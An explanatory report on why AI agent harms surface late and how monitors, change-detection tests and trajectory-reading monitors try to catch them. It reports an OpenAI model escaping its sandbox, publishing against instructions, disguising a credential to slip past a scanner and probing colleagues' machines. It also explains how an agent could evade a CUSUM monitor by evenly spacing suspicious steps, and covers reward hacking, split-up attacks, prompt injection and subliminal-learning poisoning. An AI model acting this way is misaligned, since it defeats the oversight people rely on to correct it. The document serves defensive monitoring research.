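# Detecting and correcting AI harms that appear late or indirectly

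## What is a long-horizon harm, and when is it caught too late?

A long-horizon harm is one that becomes visible only after many steps, a long delay or an indirect causal chain. Someone who receives an insulting e-mail from an AI system sees the harm immediately. But if the system draws up hospital rosters with slightly too little rest between shifts, the harm may show up months later as resignations and mistakes on the ward, and few people will connect these to the rosters. Such harms existed before AI, but they have become a practical problem for AI developers because AI systems now do long stretches of work with nobody watching each step.

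An agent is an AI system that acts in an environment over a series of steps, for example by running code or calling tools. Most current agents consist of a large language model with tools, a memory and some means of planning, according to the survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026). An agent's trajectory is the ordered record of everything it sees and does in one run, such as the files it opens, the commands it runs and the error messages it receives. An overseer is the person, group or system that judges the agent's behaviour and can change or stop it. A monitor is a program or person with the narrower job of reading the behaviour and raising an alarm or stopping the agent. A security team might oversee a thousand agents and rely on a monitor to pick out the few trajectories that need review. Qi and colleagues note that human oversight of agents is increasingly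 intermittent, and that a minor error early in a trajectory can cascade into high-impact actions.

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, a scoring rule turns the result into a number called the reward, and training makes behaviour more likely when a higher reward follows it. Training usually aims at the return, which is the sum of present and future rewards with later ones counted for less:

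$$\text{return} = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty that arrives 100 steps after an action keeps about 37% of its weight, and one that arrives 500 steps after keeps less than 1%. A penalty that would arrive after the training attempt ends has no weight. The horizon of a training method, a prediction or a monitor is how far ahead it counts consequences, in steps or in time.

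### Steps, delay and indirect causes

A harm spread over many steps is hard to catch because the evidence is scattered among them, even though the steps may take only ten minutes in total. Suppose an agent repairing a database copies customer records into a test folder to reproduce a bug. Two hundred steps later, it opens the folder to an outside contractor who needs a sample file. Copying records for a test is routine, and so is sharing a test folder. A reviewer looking at the sharing won't see the leak unless she remembers the copying.

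A single action can cause harm that appears only later. *SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a safeguard that forecasts the consequences of an agent's actions, mentions an agent that cleans out log files. No one notices a problem until a later audit, when the auditors cannot trace what happened. A reviewer reading the trajectory when the agent acted, however carefully, would have had to predict the damage because it had not yet occurred.

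When an AI causes harm indirectly, the harm passes through other people's decisions, and the overseer often can't undo it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was told to post its results in a public programming contest only to the company's Slack, but published them on GitHub instead. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and a series of later record submissions cite it, including one by a competitor's model. The harm was mild, since what leaked was a training trick, but closing the post could not remove the trick from other people's code.

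These difficulties often occur together. OpenAI's model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain it, before it could publish anything, so it took many steps before the indirect spread began. An agent that ranks job applicants could combine all three difficulties. It could make thousands of small rankings that managers act on, and the workforce could become skewed for years before somebody notices.

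### Accident, misuse and learned strategy

Two agents can take the same harmful action for different reasons. In an accident, the agent overlooks something and causes harm that nobody wants and that nothing in its training favours. A user can also direct the harm, either openly or by splitting the task into requests that look harmless. An outsider can direct it too, as in the attacks Qi and colleagues describe, where instructions hidden in a web page or document take over the agent that reads them.

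The agent may also have learned a harmful strategy because training rewarded it. If training rewarded a coding agent whenever the tests passed, and weakening the tests was easier than repairing the code, the agent will have become more likely to weaken tests. Researchers call this reward hacking. It looks like an accident because it requires no ill will, but unlike an accident, it has a persistent cause.

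The origin of a harm affects what evidence an overseer can expect to find. An agent that causes harm by mistake has no reason to hide the evidence, but a malicious user does, and will try to keep each request below the level that triggers the monitor. A learned strategy can appear in every copy of the model, so stopping one run doesn't remove the tendency. If training penalised the agent whenever a monitor caught it, the strategy may also include ways to evade the monitor.

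An overseer may not be able to tell from the trajectory alone why an agent caused harm. For example, an agent might upgrade shared software and break another team's service. It may have failed to check who else used the software, its user may have wanted the service down, or its training may have rewarded it for finishing tasks without penalizing it for what broke afterwards.

### The timeline

Whatever the origin of the harm, the same events decide whether a correction comes in time. The agent acts, and at some point the first usable evidence appears, meaning something that a monitor or overseer could read and reasonably act on. The alarm comes when one of them reads it and recognises a problem. The response is to find the cause, stop the agent and undo the damage. There is also a point of no return, after which nobody can prevent or reverse the harm by any acceptable means. The harm may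 become visible to the people it affects before that point, in which case they can raise the alarm themselves, or long after it.

A correction succeeds if

$$T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{respond}} < T_{\text{no return}}$$

where $T_{\text{detect}}$ runs from the action to the alarm, $T_{\text{respond}}$ from the alarm to the end of the response, and $T_{\text{no return}}$ from the action to the point of no return.

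The intervention window is the time between the first usable evidence of a harm and the point of no return. To correct the harm in time, the lag between evidence and alarm plus the time to respond must fit within this window. The window is negative if the first usable evidence appears after the point of no return. In that case, even an instant alarm and response would fail, so a faster monitor of the same evidence wouldn't help. The overseer needs either earlier evidence, which may mean a forecast made before the action runs, or a way to delay the point of no return.

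### A Python upgrade, hour by hour

Chen and colleagues report a case that shows how these times interact. An agent had to set up a project in Python, a programming language that many operating systems also use internally. The instructions did not mention a virtual environment, which is a private copy of Python for a single project. An agent in this position may get the project working by changing the Python version of the whole machine. A safeguard that judges each action by its present effects would probably allow this as a harmless upgrade. But the package manager (the program that installs and updates software) and several critical services depended on the old version, and repairing the damage can require reinstalling the system.

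The paper gives no times, so the ones here are illustrative. The agent changes the Python version at 10:00 on a Monday. The machine saves a snapshot of its disk every night at 22:00 and keeps the latest two. Sunday's snapshot is the last one with the old Python, and Tuesday's will overwrite it, 36 hours after the change. If restoring a snapshot is acceptable but reinstalling the system is not, that is the point of no return.

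At 02:00 on Tuesday, hour 16, a nightly billing job crashes and logs an error, which is the first usable evidence. An administrator reads the log at 09:00, hour 23, and raises the alarm. She needs four hours to trace the crash to the Python version and two more to restore Sunday's snapshot. $T_{\text{detect}}$ is 23 hours and $T_{\text{respond}}$ is 6, and their sum, 29, is less than 36. The intervention window was 20 hours long, and the lag and the response together used 13 of them.

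Small changes to the story reverse the result. All times in the table are hours after the agent's action.

| Variant | First evidence | Alarm | Response complete | Point of no return | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly job, log read on Tuesday morning | 16 | 23 | 29 | 36 | In time |
| Nightly job, log read on Wednesday morning | 16 | 47 | 53 | 36 | Too late |
| Job runs only on Saturdays at 02:00, staff on call | 112 | 112 | 118 | 36 | Too late |
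| Saturday job, staff on call, seven snapshots kept | 112 | 112 | 118 | 156 | In time |
| Saturday job, seven snapshots kept, log read on Monday morning | 112 | 167 | 173 | 156 | Too late |
| Monitor flags the command itself, repair takes two hours | 0 | 0 | 2 | 36 | In time |

With a Saturday job and two snapshots, the window is minus 76 hours, so checking the log more carefully would not have helped. Keeping seven snapshots makes the window 44 hours, which is enough only if somebody is on call at the weekend.

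When a monitor flags the command itself, the first evidence moves to hour 0, although nothing else about the machine has changed. Whether a line in a trajectory is usable evidence depends on what its reader knows. At 10:00 on Monday there is no error, only a command that changes a version number. A monitor will recognize the problem only if it has some information about what else on the machine uses Python.

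The table also makes the point of no return look sharper than it is. Restoring an old snapshot erases whatever people have saved on the machine since it was taken. In the variant with seven snapshots and staff on call, the restore would lose more than five days of changes. A team that could not accept that loss would have to set its point of no return earlier, and might then find that it had missed that point.

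### How long agents run

The longer an agent runs unattended, the more it can do before anyone looks. The best-known statistic on the subject does not measure this, though many readers assume that it does. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a "time horizon" for leading models, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it by the length of the task for a human expert. METR hires skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and for most of them takes the average time of the successful attempts. It then has the agent try the same tasks, fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the human time, and reads off the point where the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon therefore succeeds about half the time on work that takes a person two hours. It will often finish much sooner, since agents are typically several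 times faster than people on tasks they complete. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) describes it as the amount of serial human labour a model can replace at a 50% success rate. (The horizon of a monitor or a training method, how far ahead it counts consequences, is a separate idea that happens to share the word.)

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. Citing a report by The Information, Faisal (2026) says in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The growth rate seems more reliable than the estimates of task length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026)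 found that allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks changed doubling times by less than 10%. However, a systematic error in those human times as large as the spread between individual people would shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Figures from everyday work inside AI companies are much lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses a stricter 80% success rate and puts the task length at about nine minutes at Google and, after adjusting for faulty tasks and tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI.

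Actual running times vary widely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a simulated time of roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a set of computer-use tasks, compared with 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI writes that the actions of its long-running models may unfold over hours, days or even weeks. Total running time is also rising because people run several agents at once. OpenAI counts eight hours of continuous running as one agent workday. According to company figures in the Russian-language news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), usage rose from 0.5 to 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, with more than two-thirds of researchers running at least four agents at once by mid-October. Each researcher's agents therefore run for a combined total of about 46 hours a day, far more than one person could follow as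 it happens.

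## Why can every step look acceptable when the whole does harm?

Even an overseer with time to read everything her agents do could approve every step and miss the harm, for three reasons. Steps that are harmless individually may do harm in combination. Each step may give so little evidence of harm that her suspicion builds too slowly. Or the steps may contain something that no reader can recognise, however closely she looks. A monitor with a longer memory helps detect harmful combinations, but not a message that nobody can read.

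### A patient attack on xz Utils

Software developers faced the problem of acceptable-looking steps that do harm in combination well before they had AI agents. xz Utils is a free set of file compression tools widely used on Linux systems. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. On 29 October 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent the project a first contribution, a small file of settings for text editors. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), a second small fix followed a month later, and then more patches that seem fine even in retrospect. Collin first merged Jia Tan's code in February 2022.

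That spring "Jigar Kumar" and "Dennis Ens" began complaining on the project's mailing list that patches were waiting too long, and then that the project needed a new maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. Kumar and Ens were probably invented to push him into handing over control, since many of the e-mail addresses involved appear nowhere else on the internet. By the end of June Collin was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already", and by 30 December 2022 Jia Tan was adding code to the project directly. A co-maintainer's code did not need anyone else's approval (The Intercept, 2024).

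Through 2023 Jia Tan mostly did a maintainer's ordinary work, such as publishing releases, and also arranged to receive the reports from an automated bug-hunting service. A contributor called Hans Jansen submitted a change that could have been an innocent speed improvement, but the later attack relied on it. Jia Tan did not add the backdoor, a hidden way for the attacker to run commands on other people's machines, until 23 February 2024. It was hidden in the project's test files, where nobody was likely to look closely. The next day's release included the backdoor, and two days later Debian, a major version of Linux, added that release to its development branch.

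The backdoor came almost 28 months after the first patch. A reviewer checking each contribution separately would have found almost nothing to reject in that time. Even someone who read the whole history on 22 February 2024 would mostly have seen a diligent volunteer taking over work from an overworked one. The final step was bad in itself, but it could succeed only because the earlier ones had given Jia Tan trust, publishing rights and a convenient hook in the code.

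The discovery owed a lot to luck. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, told other developers that he had noticed odd symptoms on his Debian systems over several weeks. Remote logins were using a lot of processor time, and a memory-checking tool was reporting errors. He traced the symptoms to xz and warned Debian privately on 28 March 2024. Debian withdrew the release the same day, and Freund went public the next. *XZ Backdoor Attack*, an account by the software-security company Xygeni, reports that Freund called the discovery accidental and said it had taken many coincidences.

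The first usable evidence had appeared on 4 March, when users of Red Hat's versions of Linux began to see the memory errors. Jia Tan responded four days later with a false fix, then quietly altered the backdoor to stop the errors. When the alarm came, 24 days after the first evidence, the backdoor was already in development and test versions of Debian and Fedora. If it had run a little faster, logins might not have been slow enough for anyone to investigate. We also can't infer from one lucky catch how many similar attempts have gone unnoticed.

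Steps can combine to cause harm without anyone intending it, as with the leak of customer records in the database example. A user can also produce a harmful combination on purpose by splitting up a harmful request.

### What a monitor can enforce by watching and halting

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out what one simple kind of monitor can achieve in principle. The monitor checks each step a program is about to take, records the steps so far and can halt the program. It has no other information, such as the program's code, what the program will do next or what it would have done in other circumstances. Firewalls and most of the protection built into operating systems work this way.

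Such a monitor can enforce a rule only if every violation shows within a finite stretch of a single run. Write $\sigma$ for a run and $\sigma[..i]$ for its first $i$ steps. For an enforceable rule, whenever $\sigma$ breaks it,

$$\exists i \;\; \forall \tau: \;\; \sigma[..i]\,\tau \text{ breaks the rule.}$$

In words, there is some step $i$ after which no continuation $\tau$ could make the run acceptable again. Computer scientists call a rule of this form a safety property, which roughly means that some definite bad thing never happens. (The word is much narrower here than in "AI safety".)

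A monitor can catch a harmful combination of steps even when each step is allowed on its own. One of Schneider's examples is a rule that lets a program read files and send messages, but not send a message after reading a file. To enforce it, the monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file and, if it has, halt the program at its next attempt to send a message. A similar rule would have stopped the leak of customer records. The monitor would mark any folder that received customer data and block the agent from sharing a marked folder, no matter how many steps later it tried.

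But someone has to think of the combination beforehand and describe it completely. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them deep inside it, and the rule must cover them all. The monitor must also see every relevant step, and the program must be unable to tamper with the monitor. Preventing tampering is harder with an agent that has broad access to a computer than it was with the small programs of 2000.

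A cautious overseer can guard against harms she hasn't imagined by adopting a stricter rule, but that rule may also hinder harmless work. In the xz case, a rule that no maintainer may publish a release alone would have been enforceable, but it would have burdened every honest volunteer on a project already short of them. Schneider points out that a stricter enforceable rule always protects whatever a looser one would, but may also forbid harmless runs, as the strictest possible rule does by forbidding everything.

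A monitor that can only stop a program cannot enforce some rules, however well they are written. One example is the rule that a customer who has paid must eventually receive the service. The seller might still deliver later, so no finite part of the run proves a violation. A deadline makes violations detectable, but stopping the program doesn't help it meet the deadline. If the harm is that a hospital's order for medicines doesn't go out by Friday, halting the ordering agent on Thursday makes that harm more likely.

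Rules about influence are unenforceable for a different reason. An overseer can't tell from any one run whether an agent marks down job applicants for their age, because that depends on how the agent would have ranked the same people at other ages. Schneider discusses the equivalent question for programs, whether information flows from one value to another, which also requires comparing runs. The overseer can investigate by rerunning the agent with altered ages, but that goes beyond watching what it does.

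Harms that occur after an agent's run ends don't appear in the record the monitor reads. If an agent deletes log files, for example, the record won't include the audit that later fails because they are missing. A monitor can still enforce a ban on deleting logs, but that rule exists because a person predicted the harm.

Monitors that make their own forecasts fall outside the theorem. Schneider excludes them by definition because information about future steps or other possible runs would make a monitor more powerful, and he leaves open how much. His result is therefore no evidence either way about whether a predictive monitor would succeed on a run that is heading for harm but hasn't reached it. A monitor that enforces an exact rule halts the program only when the next step would break that rule. One that acts on forecasts can halt harmless runs and let harmful ones through, so its value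 depends on how good the forecasts are. Many AI monitors probably already combine the two approaches, since a language model reading an agent's trajectory tends to infer what the agent is trying to do as well as record what it has done.

Giving a monitor more control over the agent's actions can also help, even without forecasting. For example, a monitor that can hold a customer's payment until the service arrives can guarantee that nobody pays without receiving the service, which a monitor that can only halt the program cannot do.

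### When each step carries little evidence

Often nobody can specify the forbidden combination of steps, and the overseer has only a vague sign that something is wrong. Suppose a monitor labels 5% of an agent's steps as suspicious even when nothing is wrong, perhaps because of an unusual file access or an unexplained network connection. If that share later rises, no single label proves anything, so the monitor has to collect enough of them to distinguish the rise from chance.

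The standard tool for this is the CUSUM (cumulative sum) test, based on 1954 work by the statistician E. S. Page. The test keeps a running total. At each step, it adds the logarithm of the ratio of that step's probability after the change to its probability before. If the total falls below zero, it resets to zero, and if it reaches a chosen threshold, the test raises an alarm. If the change raises the share of suspicious steps from 5% to 20%, each suspicious step adds ln(0.20/0.05), or 1.39, and each ordinary step subtracts ln(0.95/0.80), or 0.17. One suspicious step followed by four ordinary ones leaves the total at 0.70, and two more suspicious ones bring it to 3.47.

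A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and a longer wait for the true one. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) describes that trade-off as the fundamental problem of the field. In 1971 Gary Lorden, a mathematician at Caltech, established how good the trade-off can get. (Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, trace much of his early work on the subject to collaborations with the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which Caltech manages for NASA.) As *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) recounts, Lorden showed that a threshold of $\ln \gamma$ keeps false alarms at least $\gamma$ steps apart on average. He also showed that when false alarms are rare, no other test that meets the same limit has a substantially shorter worst-case delay. That delay is roughly

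$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln \gamma}{D}, \qquad D = p_1 \ln\frac{p_1}{p_0} + (1-p_1)\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}$$

where $p_0$ is the normal share of suspicious steps and $p_1$ the share after the change. $D$ is the information per step, the average amount that each step contributes to the evidence once the change has happened. Its technical name is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) relates the theoretical lower limit on the delay to it.

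If the overseer will accept one false alarm per 10,000 steps, the threshold is ln(10,000), or 9.21. For a rise to 20%, the information per step is 0.2 × 1.386 − 0.8 × 0.172, or 0.140, and the delay is about 66 steps. For a rise to 6%, the information per step is only 0.00099, and the delay is about 9,300 steps. If the agent takes a step every ten seconds, these delays are about 11 minutes and 26 hours. The second rise is 15 times smaller than the first but takes about 140 times as long to detect, because for small changes the information shrinks roughly with the square of the change.

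False alarms can be made much rarer with a comparatively small increase in delay. If a thousand agents each take 100 steps an hour, one false alarm per 10,000 steps gives the security team ten false alarms every hour. To bring that down to one every ten hours, the team has to set $\gamma$ at a million. Detecting a rise to 20% then takes 99 steps instead of 66. A monitor that produces better evidence at each step helps far more than a small adjustment of the threshold.

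The formula is a first approximation, and it overstates the delays. A threshold of 9.21 guarantees an average of at least 10,000 steps between false alarms, but the true average is much higher, roughly 190,000 steps for the test tuned to 20% and over ten million for the one tuned to 6%. If the overseer lowers the thresholds until false alarms come every 10,000 steps on average, the delays drop to about 40 steps for the first test and 1,700 for the second, so the faint change still takes about 40 times as long to detect as the obvious one. Lorden's definition also assumes the least favourable history before the change, and *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* calls it pessimistic for that reason.

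An agent working towards something harmful therefore gets further by going slowly. If 20% of its steps are suspicious, it takes about ten more suspicious steps than normal in the 66 steps before the alarm. If 6% are suspicious, it takes about 93 more in 9,300 steps. If each extra step advances the harmful plan, the slow agent gets nine times as far before the alarm. With the lower thresholds the advantage is smaller, with about 17 extra steps for the slow agent and six for the fast one. The monitor must also carry its total over from one run to the next. If it starts afresh every 500 steps, it will rarely gather enough evidence to detect the slow agent.

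The calculation assumes that steps are independent, that the monitor knows both rates, and that the rate changes once and stays changed. Real steps are seldom independent. An agent debugging network code, for example, will make one odd connection after another for good reasons. Lai showed in 1998 that CUSUM remains close to optimal for many kinds of dependent data. *Sequential change-point detection* gives the main condition, which is that the average evidence per step settles to a constant over time. The overseer must still know what dependence looks like in normal work, or she will mistake an ordinary cluster of odd steps for a change in the rate.

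The rates are a bigger worry, because a test tuned for a large rise is slow to detect a small one. If a test is tuned for a rise to 20% and fewer than about 11% of steps are suspicious, ordinary steps subtract more from the total than suspicious ones add, so the total keeps falling back to zero. The test would detect a rise to 6% only when suspicious steps happened to cluster, typically after tens of thousands of steps. The overseer can run several tests tuned to different rates side by side, but then she has to deal with the false alarms from all of them.

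All of this also assumes that the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on the test, which is reasonable for a machine part wearing out but much less so for an agent that can adapt. Suppose the agent can tell which of its steps the monitor will label as suspicious, and it takes exactly one of them in every ten. Each suspicious step adds 1.39 to the total of the test tuned for 20%. The nine ordinary steps that follow would subtract 1.55, so the total is back at zero before the next suspicious one. The agent has doubled its rate of suspicious steps and will never set off the alarm. If it had taken them at random 10% of the time, a chance cluster would eventually have set it off. The even spacing breaks the assumption of independence, so Lorden's result no longer applies.

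A second test could look for suspiciously even spacing, but the agent might then find another pattern. It doesn't need to understand statistics, because training that penalises alarms reinforces any pattern that doesn't trigger them. In the extreme case, the agent's harmful steps look exactly like its ordinary ones, so $D$ is zero and the monitor can't tell them apart however long it runs.

### When the channel itself looks harmless

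One AI model can pass a trait to another through data in which a reader would see no sign of it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which repeats part of the work, describes the design. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and train a "student" model on the rest. The student never sees the instruction about cats, but when asked for its favourite animal, it may answer "cat" much more often than it did before the training.

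Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but only for a few animals in Qwen2.5-7B, a small model whose weights anyone can download. The effect requires the teacher and student to share a base model, the trained network from which both start. This suggests that the numbers don't contain a code that any reader could learn to decipher. The instruction about cats slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks, and a student built on the same network can learn to match them by acquiring the associated preference. Schrodi and colleagues, whose 2025 study Nief and colleagues build on, traced the effect to the places in the lists where teacher and student would choose different digits. When they left those places out of the training, the effect disappeared.

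Nief and colleagues used 10,000 number lists for each training set and asked each student 50 differently worded questions, 100 times each. They trained the students with LoRA, a low-compute method that leaves the original network unchanged and adds a small correction. The rank of the correction limits how complex it can be. Each training conversation began with Qwen's default system prompt, a standing instruction that identifies the model as Qwen, a helpful assistant. The table gives the percentage of answers that contained the animal's name, at the rank that worked best for that animal.

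| Animal | LoRA rank | Before training | After training, same system prompt | After training, empty system prompt | After training, ChatGPT system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owl | 64 | 1.3 | 21.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Cat | 8 | 9.5 | 39.0 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Eagle | 128 | 4.7 | 71.9 | 7.9 | 11.7 |
| Wolf | 32 | 8.9 | 50.4 | 12.9 | 19.9 |

The effect is large with the familiar system prompt and mostly disappears with a different one. The untrained model's favourites also seem to vary with the prompt, so small differences in the last two columns mean little. The effect weakened at very low and very high ranks, and it disappeared when the researchers trained the whole network instead of adding a correction. It did not appear for dolphins at any rank. It appeared in Google's Gemma 3 but barely in Meta's Llama 3.1. Two sets of number lists from the same teacher could also differ a good deal in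 how strongly they passed on the preference.

Nief and colleagues conclude from these results that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA. That seems right for the open models they tested, but it is less certain for OpenAI's models, which gave the strongest and most consistent results in the original work. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service trains models, so outside researchers can't check whether the same explanation holds for them. The replication also covers only preferences for animals, trees and bands, so it is unclear whether other traits depend as heavily on the prompt.

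A tester can also miss a fragile trait before release. If she tests the owl student with an empty system prompt, she will see owls in 1% of answers and conclude that nothing is wrong, but customers who use the default prompt will see them in 21%. The conditions that switch the trait on can be hard to guess. When Nief and colleagues moved the text of Qwen's system prompt to the start of the user's message, the owl preference rose to 57.9%. When they used a ChatGPT system prompt for both training and testing, the share of wolves rose to 97.9%, at a LoRA rank where the Qwen prompt had produced 20.8%. They warn that an attacker could use the effect to poison training data, especially as many commercial fine-tuning services rely on LoRA.

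More careful reading won't solve this, because the lists of numbers look innocent however many are read. They do contain evidence, since the teacher's numbers differ from those it would have produced without the instruction. But to find the difference, an investigator needs access to the model and has to run it both with and without the suspected trait. Schneider identified the same obstacle for information flow, where the answer depends on runs that never took place. An overseer who can't make the comparison has to go by where the data came from. If she knows that a model has a fault, she should be wary of training a closely related model on its output, even when that output is only numbers.

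## How well do monitors that read the whole trajectory work?

When nobody can say in advance which combination of steps to forbid, an overseer can give the whole trajectory to a language model and ask whether the agent is working toward something it shouldn't do. In tests, such monitors are good at telling harmful runs from harmless ones but much worse at raising the alarm at the right moment. Because harmful runs are rare, most of their alarms may be false.

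### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI adopted a monitor of this kind in 2026, after problems with the same internal model that published its contest results on GitHub. OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods and allowed only limited, monitored use inside the company. Earlier models usually gave up when they ran into the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept trying, and it misbehaved in ways that pre-deployment tests had not captured.

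In one case, the model was working on a problem and tried to get other systems' private solutions from the system that evaluated them. A scanner detected a login credential and blocked the attempt, so the model disguised the credential to keep the scanner from recognising it. The model was open about this in its comments to the user and in its written reasoning. The scanner checked only for credentials and missed the disguised one, but anyone reading the trajectory in order would have understood what the model was doing.

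OpenAI paused access to the model and made four changes. It built new tests from the failures it had seen. It trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, which its models had done badly. It added a monitor that reads the trajectory as it grows and looks for signs that the model is getting around a user's constraint or a safety boundary. It also gave users a better view of what the model had done in a session and where the monitor had intervened.

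OpenAI then replayed a small set of the internal tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more misaligned actions", and OpenAI judged every action they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and had seen no serious circumvention when it published its account several weeks later, on 20 July 2026.

The replay is weak evidence. OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks, the share of bad actions caught or the number of harmless sessions interrupted, although it describes the first version of the safeguards as deliberately conservative. A model rarely does the same thing twice, and OpenAI could not rebuild the environments exactly, so some bad actions may not have recurred. The tasks also came from the incidents that had inspired the safeguards, so success on them tells us little about how the monitor would handle new kinds of failure.

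The low severity of the misses is debatable too, because two of them look more serious when judged by what the model attempted than by what resulted. In one, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on its machine, which did no damage only because it timed out before it ran. In another, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried, unsuccessfully, to enter some that belonged to other employees.

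### How such a monitor works

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a monitor by what it reads, how often it checks, and how it turns what it reads into a score. Typically, the agent proposes an action, such as running a command, and a program sends the proposal to a second language model with the user's request and some record of the earlier steps. The second model writes a few sentences of reasoning and gives a suspicion score from 1 to 10. If the score reaches a threshold, the program pauses the run or alerts someone. Otherwise, the agent continues until the next check.

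Keeping track of earlier steps is the difficult part. The simplest monitors reread the entire trajectory at every check, which takes a lot of compute on a run lasting days. Pramod and colleagues cite 2026 work by Arike and others, who found that monitors often do better when given less text. One remedy is to use one model call to copy out the relevant passages and another to score only those.

A monitor can also keep a running record of suspicious evidence. Pramod and colleagues describe an experiment by Hills and others (2026) in which an agent spread a covert task over several code submissions. Only a monitor that tracked how suspicious evidence built up caught the task, while those that were just given more history missed it. The CUSUM test uses the same idea, but here a language model supplies the evidence, so the monitor probably faces much the same trade-off between false alarms and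 delay that Lorden described.

When OpenAI's monitor raises an alarm, it pauses the session and alerts the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. This suits accidents, because the user knows what she asked for. It would not stop a malicious user, who would press continue, so a monitor for misuse has to report to someone else.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that a monitor decide only whether a case meets the rule for escalation and leave the substantive decision to a person. She should receive a statement of what is at stake and a question she can answer in one line, early enough for her answer to change the outcome. If the agent keeps working while she thinks, the situation she is judging may no longer exist by the time she replies.

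### Split-up requests and the harm window

Much of the research on monitoring sequences concerns misuse, including decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful request into smaller ones. In 2025, Yueh-Han Chen and others released DecomposedHarm, a dataset of harmful agent tasks split up in this way and checked by people. They also built sequential monitors, which read a user's requests cumulatively and judge whether together they serve a harmful goal. Mixing in random harmless requests made the attacks harder to recognise.

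The 2025 work counted any alarm as a success if it came at or before the request that made the harmful goal achievable. An alarm on the user's very first message therefore earned full credit. Pramod and colleagues wanted to know whether monitors could also pick the right moment, so they gave each harmful transcript a harm window. The window opens when the agent first commits to doing anything harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. If $E$ is the opening message, $O$ the closing one and $t^*$ the message that triggers the first alarm, the monitor gets credit only if

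$$E \le t^* \le O.$$

In one transcript, the agent drafts a fraudulent e-mail at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. The window for a timely alarm runs from message 25 to message 68. An alarm at message 1 would be too early because the agent had not yet done anything wrong, and one at message 71 would be too late because the agent had already sent the data.

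The benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts, including the split-up tasks from 2025, harmless counterparts, versions with harmless requests mixed in, and attacks through hidden instructions (prompt injection). Gemma 4, an open model from Google, wrote the agent's side of every transcript and simulated its tool results. Pramod and colleagues tested 17 set-ups, allowing each to raise false alarms on at most 10% of harmless transcripts. The table shows four of them with Gemma 4 as the monitor. AUC is the chance that a harmful transcript gets a higher suspicion score than a harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

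| What the monitor reads and judges | Split-up requests: AUC | Flagged at any time | Flagged inside the window | Injection: AUC | Flagged inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message only; the agent's action | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 0.92 | 62% |
| Everything so far; the intent of the tasks together | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 0.52 | none within the false-alarm limit |
| Everything so far; the agent's current action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 0.99 | 95% |
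| Extracted passages | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 0.99 | 90% |

Reading the whole trajectory raises the share of split-up attacks caught from 78% to about 95%. What the monitor judges matters at least as much. A monitor that judges the intent of the tasks is useless against injection, probably because the harmless transcripts contain the same malicious instructions as the harmful ones and differ only in that the agent refuses to follow them. Only a monitor that judges the agent's actions can tell the two apart.

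Nearly all the alarms that missed the window on split-up requests came too early, which still leaves plenty of time to stop a harmful run. Many were also close to correct. Pramod and colleagues inspected 21 of them and found that they often fell on preparatory steps, with only one raised before any harmful content had appeared. Opening the window four messages sooner raised the share of alarms inside it by 14 to 27 percentage points. However, a human reviewer responding to an early alarm may look at a preparatory step, find nothing wrong and let the run continue.

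More worryingly, with most of the models tested, monitors that judge actions still flagged 28% to 48% of transcripts in which the agent refused at the exact point where it would otherwise have committed to the harm. These monitors evidently respond partly to how dangerous a conversation sounds, even when the agent does nothing dangerous.

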